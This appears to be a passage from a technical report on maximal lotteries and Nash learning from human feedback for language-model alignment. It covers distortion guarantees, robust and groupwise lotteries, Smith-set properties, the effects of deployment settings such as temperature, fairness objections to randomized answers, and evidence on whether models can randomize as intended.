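| Maximal lottery (A 50%, B 20%, C 30%) | 0.50 | 0.575 |

A reward maximizer gives B, which is the best response in one case and the worst in the other. The lottery's expected result is a weighted average of the three, so it falls between the best and the worst in both cases. The argument for randomizing is that a developer who sees only the votes can't tell which response is best, and spreading the probability across all three limits the damage from guessing wrong.

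In this example, the maximal lottery improves the worst case only slightly. Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 and their last 0, but their second could be worth anything in between. The lottery then guarantees 57% of the best response's average utility, compared with 54% for always giving B and 53% for always giving A. Giving each response a third of the time guarantees 62%. The maximal lottery protects against losing comparisons, which isn't quite the same as protecting against unknown utilities.

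### Winning often and winning big

A forum post called *Maximal lotteries for value learning* gives an example with a much larger difference. Ann asks a robot, Bob, to buy her favourite fruit. Bob knows only that she likes one of apples, bananas and oranges, with equal probability, and doesn't like the other two at all. He can buy ten of one fruit or a basket with one of each. Each of Ann's three possible tastes counts as a voter. The basket is better than ten apples unless Ann likes apples, so it wins two votes out of three. It beats ten bananas and ten oranges by the same margin, so the maximal lottery always buys the basket. But the basket gives Ann one piece of fruit she likes, while ten of any one fruit would give her 3.3 on average.

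The post's author accepts the basket as the right choice for Bob. If Bob can ask Ann first, he will, and then buy ten of her favourite. More generally, the author proves that free information about the user's tastes never hurts an agent that follows this rule. But the author acknowledges that an agent certain of the user's utility function still wouldn't maximize it. If the user cares only about money, the agent prefers a sure $10 to a 10% chance of $1,000, because the sure $10 is better 90% of the time. The agent also prefers a 60% chance of $101 to a sure $100, so ordinary caution doesn't explain its choices. The author calls the rule "weird" for a single gamble, and notes that it approaches maximizing expected utility when the same gamble is repeated many times.

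Bob can count the fruit, so he is ignoring information he has. A developer who sees only pairwise choices has no such count, but the choices may still contain some information about how much people care.

### What wavering reveals

People who barely care which of two responses they get may choose almost at random, while people who care a lot will choose consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build on this idea. In their model, each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values two responses at u and v picks the first with probability

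σ(η(u − v)).

The number η measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. Gölz and colleagues call it β, which this report already uses for the weight of the KL penalty. They suggest a value of about 4.6, at which someone comparing the best possible response with the worst picks the worst 1% of the time.

This changes both examples in which the votes didn't reflect the stakes. In the case with unequal stakes, people who value B and C equally now toss a coin between them, so B loses its majority over C. A beats B 65% of the time and C 52% of the time. That makes A the Condorcet winner, so the minimax policy always gives A, which is the best response. In the fruit example, if ten pieces of the right fruit are worth 1 and one piece is worth 0.1, ten apples now beat the basket 59% of the time.

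Wavering doesn't reveal everything, so Gölz and colleagues ask how much utility a method can lose. They measure this by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. They prove that for the maximal lottery, with unlimited data, the distortion is

η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. With η at 4.6 it is about 2.34, so the lottery always delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average.

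The proof is short. With η at 4.6, it goes as follows.

1. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the chance that a person picks the first response, minus one half, is at most 1.15u − 0.49v.
2. Write W for the lottery's average utility and W* for that of the best policy. Averaging the inequality over people and responses shows that the lottery's win rate against the best policy, minus one half, is at most 1.15W − 0.49W*.
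3. No policy beats the lottery, so its win rate against the best policy is at least one half.
4. Therefore 1.15W − 0.49W* is at least zero, and W is at least 0.43 times W*.

No method can guarantee more if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. People choose very consistently when they care strongly and waver when they hardly care, so every pair of responses splits almost exactly 50–50. Adjusting the group sizes slightly makes the split exact. The special response then has an average utility of about 0.023, against 0.0098 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

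If each person makes several comparisons, a method might find the special response by grouping answers by person. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to many voting rules, including Borda and maximal lotteries.

### Why reward maximization has worse guarantees

Without a KL penalty, a reward maximizer gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximizer's distortion is at most the square of the lottery's, or about 5.5 when η is 4.6. They also prove that the maximizer's distortion is always higher than the lottery's if there are three or more responses, and that it grows at least in proportion to η.

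Keeping the policy close to a reference model makes the worst case much worse. Their proof uses an example like this one, with three responses X, Y and Z and η at 4.6:

| Response | Worth to 96% of people | Worth to the other 4% | Average utility | Win rate against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 50% |

Suppose nearly every comparison in the data involves Z. The reward model then scores Y slightly higher than X, because Y does slightly better against Z. If the reference model almost never produces Z, the KL limit rules out Z, and the policy has to choose between X and Y. A reward maximizer chooses Y, although X has five times Y's average utility and 70% of people would pick X over Y. In examples of this kind, the loss can grow exponentially with η.

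Nash learning avoids this mistake by using direct comparisons between X and Y, provided the data contain enough of them to estimate the preference between the two. The same guarantee holds under a KL limit or penalty against policies that are at least as close to the reference model.

The example depends on comparison data whose responses are very different from the reference model's. Many developers have people compare the reference model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward maximization can do in that case. They show that its distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

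### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof doesn't assume cyclic preferences, and it applies equally when the minimax policy always gives the same response. It is therefore an argument for maximizing win rate, and it supports randomizing only where doing so achieves the best worst-case win rate.

A guarantee of 43% is also modest. With only two responses, a coin toss guarantees half of the best average utility. A better worst case also doesn't mean a better result in ordinary cases. If second choices are worth half as much as first choices, the A/B/C population still has a cycle when people waver as the model predicts. The reward maximizer still gives B, which averages 0.55, while the lottery still averages about 0.50.

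The guarantee also requires everyone's utilities to be on the same scale, and everyone to waver to the same degree when the stakes are the same. Someone who is decisive about trivial differences will be counted as caring a great deal about them. This may happen with labelers who apply a written guideline, because they can be consistent about responses that make no difference to them personally. As η grows, people's choices reveal less about how strongly they feel, and the guarantee eventually becomes useless.

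Finally, average utility can be high even when some people get very bad results. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a varied population.

### Groups the lottery fails

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the lottery can fail a particular group. The paper uses lotteries to choose among whole AI models, but the same mathematics applies to responses. In its example, English-speaking users prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 1 to Model 3, each by 80–20. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1, also by 80–20, which creates a cycle.

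If slightly more than half the users speak English, Model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it, although 80% of Spanish speakers would rather have Model 3. If slightly fewer than half do, the lottery picks Models 1 and 3 about half the time each. A small change in who votes can therefore greatly change which model everyone gets.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst-case win rate across all rivals and a range of possible populations. The developer sets how much of the population's weight could shift between groups. Setting this to zero gives the ordinary maximal lottery, while setting it to the maximum protects every group as if that group were the whole population. In the example, the fully robust lottery picks Model 1 two-thirds of the time and Model 2 one-third. Its win rate is at least 40% in both groups, whereas always picking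 Model 1 wins only 20% of the time against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. English speakers are worse off under this lottery, since 60% of them would prefer Model 1 to what it gives them.

If each of the three groups in the A/B/C population counts separately, the fully robust lottery gives each response a third of the time. This policy also did best earlier, when second choices could be worth anything. It still isn't very good for anyone, because each group prefers its own favourite to the lottery's answer 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Under the ordinary maximal lottery, the figure is 90% for the worst-off group, which ranks B first.

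Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouping the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust version chose it 36% of the time, DeepSeek R1 30%, Llama 4 Maverick 27% and Claude Opus 4 about 7%. On held-out votes, greater robustness raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly for the best-served. The researchers found a similar trade-off in a second dataset, HUMAINE, grouped by the annotators' ethnicity.

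Robust lotteries protect only the groups that the developer has identified. They are also still based on wins, regardless of how much is at stake, so a group that loses often but cares little gets as much protection as one that loses just as often and cares a lot.

### Giving different groups different lotteries

If a developer knows which groups a user belongs to, the policy can differ between groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half the users value only one response and half value only another. Any fixed lottery between the two responses gives an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that recognizes the two types of user averages 1.

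Separate training works when groups don't overlap, but a user may be both over 60 and an expert, and can receive only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries. After each comparison, the algorithm updates every group that user belongs to.

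They prove that, with enough data, the policy meets Gölz and colleagues' distortion bound in every named group at once, even though each user makes only one comparison. The ordinary maximal lottery meets it only for the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means the policy serves that group almost as well as any policy within the limit could. Small groups need a larger dataset, because the error depends on how many of their members take part.

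Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on features such as age and coffee expertise. They trained it on one comparison per person, derived from the ratings, and measured utility with other people's ratings. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different kinds of reader. The table shows the distortion in whichever group did worst, averaged over many runs.

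| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning served the worst-off group less well than choosing at random, although it raised the population's average utility. People in these runs always picked the option they had rated higher, so the theory gave no guarantee. The methods in the coffee study ranked in the same order when choices were moderately noisy. The differences are small partly because a KL limit kept every policy fairly close to choosing at random.

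These gains came from knowing something about the users, since Nash learning also randomizes.

### Staying within the top set

Even when there is no Condorcet winner, there may be a group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group. Voting theorists call the smallest such group the Smith set. If we add a fourth response to the A/B/C example and it loses to the other three, the Smith set contains A, B and C.

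Liu and colleagues proved that Nash learning never uses a response outside this set, provided that no two responses tie. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask when this remains true if training replaces each preference share t with some other score Ψ(t). If Ψ is continuous at one half, the policy always stays within the Smith set exactly when

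Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) whenever t < ½.

A win by some margin must raise the score as much as a loss by the same margin lowers it, and a loss must always score worse than a tie. The exact size of the scores doesn't matter. For example, using log odds instead of shares changes the A/B/C lottery only from 50%, 20% and 30% to about 52%, 19% and 29%.

The result also covers errors in the preference model. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of people prefer response A to response B, but predicts that 45% prefer B to A when the two are entered in the opposite order. These add up to 105%, so the condition fails. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use allow this. A developer can fix it by averaging the predictions from both orders.

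Staying within the Smith set respects majorities, but it can leave people worse off. Suppose everyone in the A/B/C population values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0, and everyone values a fourth response, D, at 0.89. If people always pick the response they value more, D loses to A, B and C by majorities of 60% to 75%, so the lottery never selects D. The lottery gives people an average value of 0.62, while D would give everyone 0.89.

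### Matching the spread of opinion

Shi and colleagues also consider a different aim, preference matching. If people split 51–49 between two responses, a preference-matching policy gives the more popular one 51% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy gives each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward.

Nash learning can't do this, because under Bradley–Terry the response with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Shi and colleagues prove that changing the game's scores doesn't help. They assume that every response gets the same fixed score against itself, and that the score for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, which pairwise preferences reveal under Bradley–Terry. No such scoring rule makes the target policy the game's only solution for every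 possible target. They did find scores for which the target is a solution, but calculating them requires either the exact target probabilities or the total number of possible responses, and developers of language models know neither.

Reward-based training can match preferences more easily. By the formula given earlier for a fully trained policy, it produces exactly the target when the KL penalty has a weight of 1 and the reference model gives every response equally often. Real reference models don't do this, but Shi and colleagues cite a modified version of RLHF that achieves the same result.

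Matching lowers average utility. If 90% of people value only one response and 10% value only another, always giving the popular one averages 0.90, while splitting the answers 90–10 averages 0.82. A developer who chooses matching accepts the lower average so that the minority sometimes gets the response it values.

### Near-duplicates

Adding an exact copy of a response does not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

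For example, suppose 50.1% of people prefer response A to response B, so the minimax policy always gives A. Someone then adds a version of B with slightly better punctuation, which 50.1% of people prefer to A and a majority prefer to the original B. The policy now always gives the new version. The better punctuation only has to change whether one person in 500 prefers A, yet everyone gets a different answer. This would matter a great deal if half the population felt strongly about getting A.

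Khalaf and colleagues prove that robust lotteries are immune to copies that do no better than the original against any rival. This immunity protects against someone adding many inferior versions of an option, but not against a slight improvement like the one above.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to make Bradley–Terry reward models less sensitive to near-copies. They weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies split the same region of that space, so each counts for less. If similar responses get similar preference shares, adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards. The developer has to choose how to measure the distance between two texts, and that choice can change the rewards.

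## What it means to deploy a model that randomizes

The near-copy of B took all the probability from A because a minimax policy's answer depends on which other responses are available. With a KL penalty, such a policy still maximizes a reward, and a short derivation shows which one.

### The reward hidden in the equilibrium

The policy π* is the equilibrium of the game in which both players incur a KL penalty of weight β. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) starts from the fact that equilibrium policies are best responses to each other. Both players use π*, so it is the best response to itself.

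1. Hold the opponent at π*. The opponent's own KL penalty is then a constant, so the other player wants the π that maximizes (average of P(y beats π*) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).
2. This is the objective of ordinary RLHF, with P(y beats π*) as the reward. By the formula given earlier for a fully trained policy, the best π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(P(y beats π*)/β).
3. The best response to π* is π*, so

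π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(P(y beats π*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes this equation as the target of every Nash learning algorithm. One can also derive it from the training rule in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), because a step of that rule leaves the policy unchanged only if the equation holds.

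RLHF would therefore produce the minimax policy if the reward model scored each response by its win rate against π*. In the A/B/C example, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each response equally often. The minimax policy then gives A 44% of the time, B 32% and C 24%. Against this policy, A wins 52.5% of comparisons, B 49.3% and C 46.3%. A developer who used those three percentages as fixed rewards in ordinary RLHF would get the same policy. Someone who saw only how often the model gives each response couldn't tell which method had produced the policy.

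We can infer less about the model from this than it seems. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization calculates differences in reward from log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the reference model. The same calculation works for any policy that can give every response the reference model can, however that policy was produced, so some reward always fits on a fixed set of responses.

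Without a KL penalty, the hidden reward explains even less. Every response wins exactly half its comparisons against the lottery of 50%, 20% and 30%, so all three have the same reward. Every policy therefore maximizes this reward, including one that always gives C.

### When the available responses change

The two descriptions stop being equivalent as soon as something changes. The table compares a developer who keeps the three win rates above as fixed rewards with one who solves the game again.

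| Change | Fixed rewards | Game solved again |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 44%, B 32%, C 24% | A 44%, B 32%, C 24% |
| β falls from 0.1 to 0.01 | A 96%, B 4%, C 0.2% | A 51%, B 21%, C 28% |
| C becomes unavailable | A 58%, B 42% | A 82%, B 18% |

With fixed rewards, the odds between A and B depend only on their two scores, so removing C doesn't change those odds. In the game, removing C changes the win rates themselves, because B did well partly by beating C.

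The contrast is greatest without a KL penalty. When C disappears, the minimax policy goes from giving A half the time to always giving A, since A beats B. A rule that kept the old five-to-two odds between A and B would give A 71% of the time and B 29%.

So the model has a reward for each set of available responses, but no single reward that covers all the sets. Whether this counts as "maximizing a utility function" depends partly on how one defines the phrase, but the distinction matters to a developer who wants to predict what the model will do after a change.

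A deployed model may not make the switch. Suppose the developer trains the lottery into a network and later adds a safety filter that blocks C and draws again. The filter doesn't change the network's probabilities, so users get A 71% of the time and B 29%. People would prefer A to that mixture 54% of the time, so the policy is no longer minimax. The developer would have to retrain the network with the filter in place.

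Best-of-Nash avoids this problem by solving the game among the candidates it has just sampled, but this makes its output depend on which candidates those are. If the ordinary model writes C only 1% of the time, 64 samples will contain no C about 53% of the time. Assuming A and B both appear, the algorithm always returns A when C is missing and returns A half the time when C is present. Over many requests, users would get A about 76% of the time, compared with 50% under the full lottery.

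Ordinary generation settings can also change the lottery. Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, and top-p sampling discards the least likely options and keeps the most likely ones whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that both change the distribution being sampled. These settings act on individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. If the first token settled which response followed, they would have these effects:

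| Setting | A | B | C | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 50% | 20% | 30% | None wins more than 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 65.8% | 10.5% | 23.7% | C wins 54% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% | C wins 56% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | C wins 60% |

A company that trains a minimax policy at one sampling temperature and serves it at another changes the response probabilities it computed in training. If customers can set the temperature, they can change those probabilities too.

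### Who shares a draw?

A lottery gives each user one response at a time. Under the A/B/C lottery, two people who ask the same question get different responses 62% of the time, and so does one person who asks it twice.

Users can also change which answer they end up with by asking again. If they press "regenerate" until they see their first choice, those who rank A first need two draws on average, those who rank C first need 3.3, and those who rank B first need five. The published odds then apply only to the first answer, and patient users are more likely to end up with their first choice.

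The developer can prevent this by fixing the draw, for example by calculating it from the user's account number and the question. The developer could even make one draw for the whole population.

| When the model draws | One user asks twice | Two users ask the same question |
|---|---|---|
| For every answer | Answers may differ | Answers may differ |
| Once per user | Same answer | Answers may differ |
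| Once for everyone | Same answer | Same answer |

All three arrangements have the same expected win rate against every rival, provided the draws are independent of people's preferences, so a developer can't use the minimax property to choose among them. With a single public draw, however, the win rate is 50% only before the draw. After it, everyone gets the same answer, which a majority would replace, and keeping that answer requires resolute choice.

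### How much does the draw matter?

Randomizing matters very little when the responses differ only in style. If the three responses are a warm, a funny and a short birthday message, nobody is wronged by getting the funny one, and anyone who dislikes it can ask for another. Some variety may even be welcome, since the same message every time would soon become tiresome.

Moral and political advice is a harder case. Suppose two sisters separately ask whether their father should move into a care home, and the AI randomly advises one that he should move and the other that he should stay. Each sister may believe that the AI took her side after weighing the facts, when another draw would have given her the opposite advice. Always giving the majority's advice also has a drawback, because it pushes millions of people in one direction. A single response that sets out the case for each option would avoid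 both problems, and people may well prefer it to the one-sided responses when they compare them. The developer should check whether the candidates include such a response before randomizing among the others.

The stakes are highest for agents, AI systems that take actions such as editing files or sending payments. A user can ignore a bad paragraph, but an agent that has deleted a folder can't regenerate it. Agents also make many linked choices. If a programming agent has to pick one of three incompatible naming schemes at each of three steps and draws from the A/B/C lottery each time, it will pick the same scheme throughout only 16% of the time. Drawing once for the whole plan fixes this, but the standard training game treats every prompt separately, so the agent has no reason to coordinate its draws.

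A worse problem is that the KL penalty never lets a response's probability reach zero. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the equilibrium can produce everything the reference model can. Under the formula for π*, a response that loses every comparison has its odds cut by a factor of e^(0.5/β) relative to one that wins half the time. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 150, so a disastrous action that the reference model takes once in 100 tasks would still happen about once in 15,000. With β at 0.008, the value in the summarization experiment, the action would in theory almost never happen. A reward model could suppress the action even with a strong KL penalty by giving it a very low score, but a win rate can't go below zero.

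Training may also fail to detect such an action. Horwitz and colleagues argue that average win rates can't distinguish a policy that occasionally produces catastrophic outputs from one with the same average that never does. If a policy wins 55% of its comparisons and then starts making a disastrous choice 1% of the time, its win rate falls only to about 54.5%. Horwitz and colleagues propose replacing the average with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, of the kind used in finance. In their experiments, this improved win rates for safety without a statistically significant loss in ordinary win rates.

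But the method still learns from which option wins each comparison, and a clumsy email and an emptied bank account can both lose 100% of the time, even though the second is far worse. For irreversible actions, it seems safer to rule out the dangerous options before choosing at random, and to make the agent ask a person when the remaining options conflict.

### Is a lottery fair?

People have long used lotteries to share out things that not everyone can have, such as school places. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a good can be fairer than simply choosing one, even though only one person gets it either way. The philosopher John Broome later argued that when several people have equal claims to something indivisible, a lottery at least gives each claim some weight. In a related argument about language models, Munos and colleagues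 say that an even mixture of responses can be better aligned with human diversity than always giving the same one.

The argument for a lottery fits a chatbot poorly in one respect, because giving one user response A doesn't stop the next user from getting B, whereas a school place that goes to one child can't go to another. If the system can find out what each user wants, it can satisfy everyone's claim by personalizing its responses, without a lottery. The case for a lottery is stronger when one answer has to serve everyone, as with a public notice, and a single public draw is then the natural way to choose it.

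The maximal lottery's probabilities are also odd if the goal is fairness. In the A/B/C population, the 35% who rank B first get their first choice 20% of the time, while the 25% who rank C first get theirs 30% of the time. The larger group does worse because each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Anyone who randomizes for fairness should probably choose the probabilities for that purpose, for instance by matching them to the size of each group.

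Randomizing raises several objections even when the odds are fair. If staff at a benefits office ask an AI model how to treat an unusual claim, two applicants in identical circumstances may get opposite decisions. Both had the same chance beforehand, so the office could say it treated them equally, but most people expect a public body to decide similar cases the same way. The rejected applicant is also entitled to a reason, and "the draw went against you" explains the difference between the two decisions without justifying it. Lawyers and advisers can give future applicants only the odds of each decision.

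Randomness also makes auditing harder. One answer is enough to show what a deterministic model does with a given prompt. If a model is supposed to give A half the time, an auditor would need about 780 answers to the same prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate is 45%, at the usual 5% significance level.

A developer can meet some of these objections by publishing the odds, recording the random number behind each answer so that an investigator can reproduce it, and giving identical cases the same draw. Today's chatbots need some of the same measures, because they sample their answers too. But their variation is mostly a by-product of how they generate text. A minimax policy is designed to randomize among answers that people disagree about, so its developer is more clearly responsible for explaining the variation.

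### When a fixed answer is good enough

If a developer cares only about how well off people end up on average, there is no need to randomize. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, prove something stronger. They measure welfare by the average of

U^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where U is a user's utility from the answer they actually receive and γ measures aversion to inequality. With γ at zero this is average utility, and larger values give more weight to people who do badly. For every value of γ, some deterministic response does at least as well as any random one. The welfare of a randomized policy is an average of the welfare from each response it might give, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

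This result covers inequality in what people receive but not in their chances of receiving it. In the earlier case of two equal groups that each value only one response, a fixed response and a coin toss for each user both satisfy half the users on average, so welfare after the draw is the same. But the coin toss gives every user an even chance beforehand, while the fixed response gives one group no chance. A developer has a reason to randomize only if that difference matters in itself, as Diamond thought it should.

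The proof also assumes a known distribution of preferences among users. The previous section's worst-case argument for randomizing concerned a developer who doesn't know people's utilities. If the developer can instead assign probabilities to the possible utilities and maximize the average, a fixed response is again good enough.

Park and colleagues also describe two alternatives to a lottery, one of which is for the model to hedge within a single answer. Their example is a user planning a trip to a city whose visitors mostly like either museums or restaurants. When aversion to inequality is high, the best itinerary can include some of each, so that neither type of visitor gets a day they hate. A lottery would give some visitors the wrong itinerary altogether. Hedging doesn't work when the options exclude each other, as when an agent must either delete a file or keep it.

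The model can also ask people what they prefer. Using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, Park and colleagues simulated a system that asks questions and then guesses which kinds each person likes. Each question reduced utility by 0.3 times the value of one correct guess. Four questions were best when only average utility mattered. When they gave more weight to the worst-off by raising a parameter, γ, the best number rose to nine at γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10. In their theoretical model, though, the best number can fall again as γ grows, so greater concern for the worst-off doesn't always justify more questions.

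### Can models randomize as intended?

A developer who still wants a lottery needs a model that gives each response with the right probability. Language models are clearly weak at this, and the usual training seems to make them worse.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, which has learned only to predict text, with four versions further trained to follow instructions. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base model's answers were fairly close to uniform. The other four all favoured 7, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version gave it most of the time. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than those from the 8-billion-parameter models.

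The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven places to hide. The opponent knew the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Llama 3.1 70B version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised training only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
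| Direct preference optimization | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu 3 recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, already did much of the damage in the hiding game, so maximizing a reward can't be the only cause.

Newer models also fail to randomize. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each equally often. An attacker who learns the guard's habits succeeds 75% of the time against perfectly random inspections. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers. Unlike the imaginary rival in Nash learning, this opponent is real and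 can directly exploit a failure to randomize.

In a test with digits from 0 to 9, Gu and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to each digit. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits, while its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

The wording of a request can also change the odds. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial models for six numbers between 1 and 49, with 200 requests to each. Each model's most common set made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers. Grok 4.5 gave its most common set 8% of the time when asked for "random numbers" and 72% of the time when asked for "lottery numbers". Żatuchin couldn't rule out that some providers had stored and reused answers. If a trained lottery were as sensitive to wording, users who phrased the same question differently would face different odds.

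In all these experiments, researchers told a model in words to be random. Nash learning instead adjusts the probabilities of the responses and leaves the draw to ordinary sampling software. This can work in simple cases. For example, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model to name each of three colours about a third of the time. So although the failures above show that a developer can't get a lottery just by asking for one, or assume that one will survive later training, they don't show that Nash learning can't produce one.

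Direct training on the odds helps. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that could usually describe a distribution correctly but not sample from it. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Scoring a batch of answers by how well the whole batch matched the target didn't help, because every answer got the same score and the training method learns only from differences within the batch. They therefore gave each answer its own reward of

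2 × (target probability − share of the other answers that match it).

Training gives a negative reward to answers that come up too often and a positive reward to answers that come up too rarely. After training, the coin's probability of heads fell to 4.1%, which was much better but still eight times too high. The method removed 79% of the error on the kinds of distribution used in training, excluding one difficult family. On five kinds not used in training, it removed 36%, while the best method without training removed 19%.

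If a model gives A too often, this reward immediately makes A less likely. Self-play mainly raises C's reward instead, so it tends to cycle. A developer with a short list of responses could therefore solve the game first, then train the model to match the resulting probabilities. But Arabi and colleagues tested only finite lists of outcomes and left free-form text for later work.

The draw can also be kept outside the model. Best-of-Nash returns a list of odds, and any random number generator can pick from it. Gu and colleagues found that models could also convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a choice. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this reliably for ten equally likely digits. Letting a model write code to generate its own random number was riskier, because the software sometimes started from the same internal state on each run and returned the same number,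 unless the prompt told the model to set a fresh starting point.

### Does anyone deploy such a policy?

No AI company appears to have announced deploying a model meant to follow a minimax lottery. Companies publish only part of what they do, so such a model could be in use. Published evidence for the approach also remains limited. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical overview from October 2026, still cites the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues as its evidence that Nash learning works.

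Larger training runs have used parts of the method. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a reward computed by comparing each response with the others the model has just written for the same prompt and averaging the results. Like the hidden reward, this reward depends on which responses are available. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on training a language model, describes a human-feedback stage that also compares the model's own responses and has no KL penalty.

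That recipe looks a lot like self-play preference optimization, but NVIDIA presents the stage as a way to improve creative writing and answers that can't be checked automatically, and sets no target for randomness. The recipe would also have trouble settling on a lottery. It divides the rewards in each batch by their spread, so at the equilibrium, where every response wins about half the time, it would magnify chance differences into full-sized updates. It has no KL penalty, so nothing pulls the policy back. A developer can therefore train on pairwise comparisons, with a reward that shifts with the alternatives, without reaching the unbeaten policy that the theory describes.
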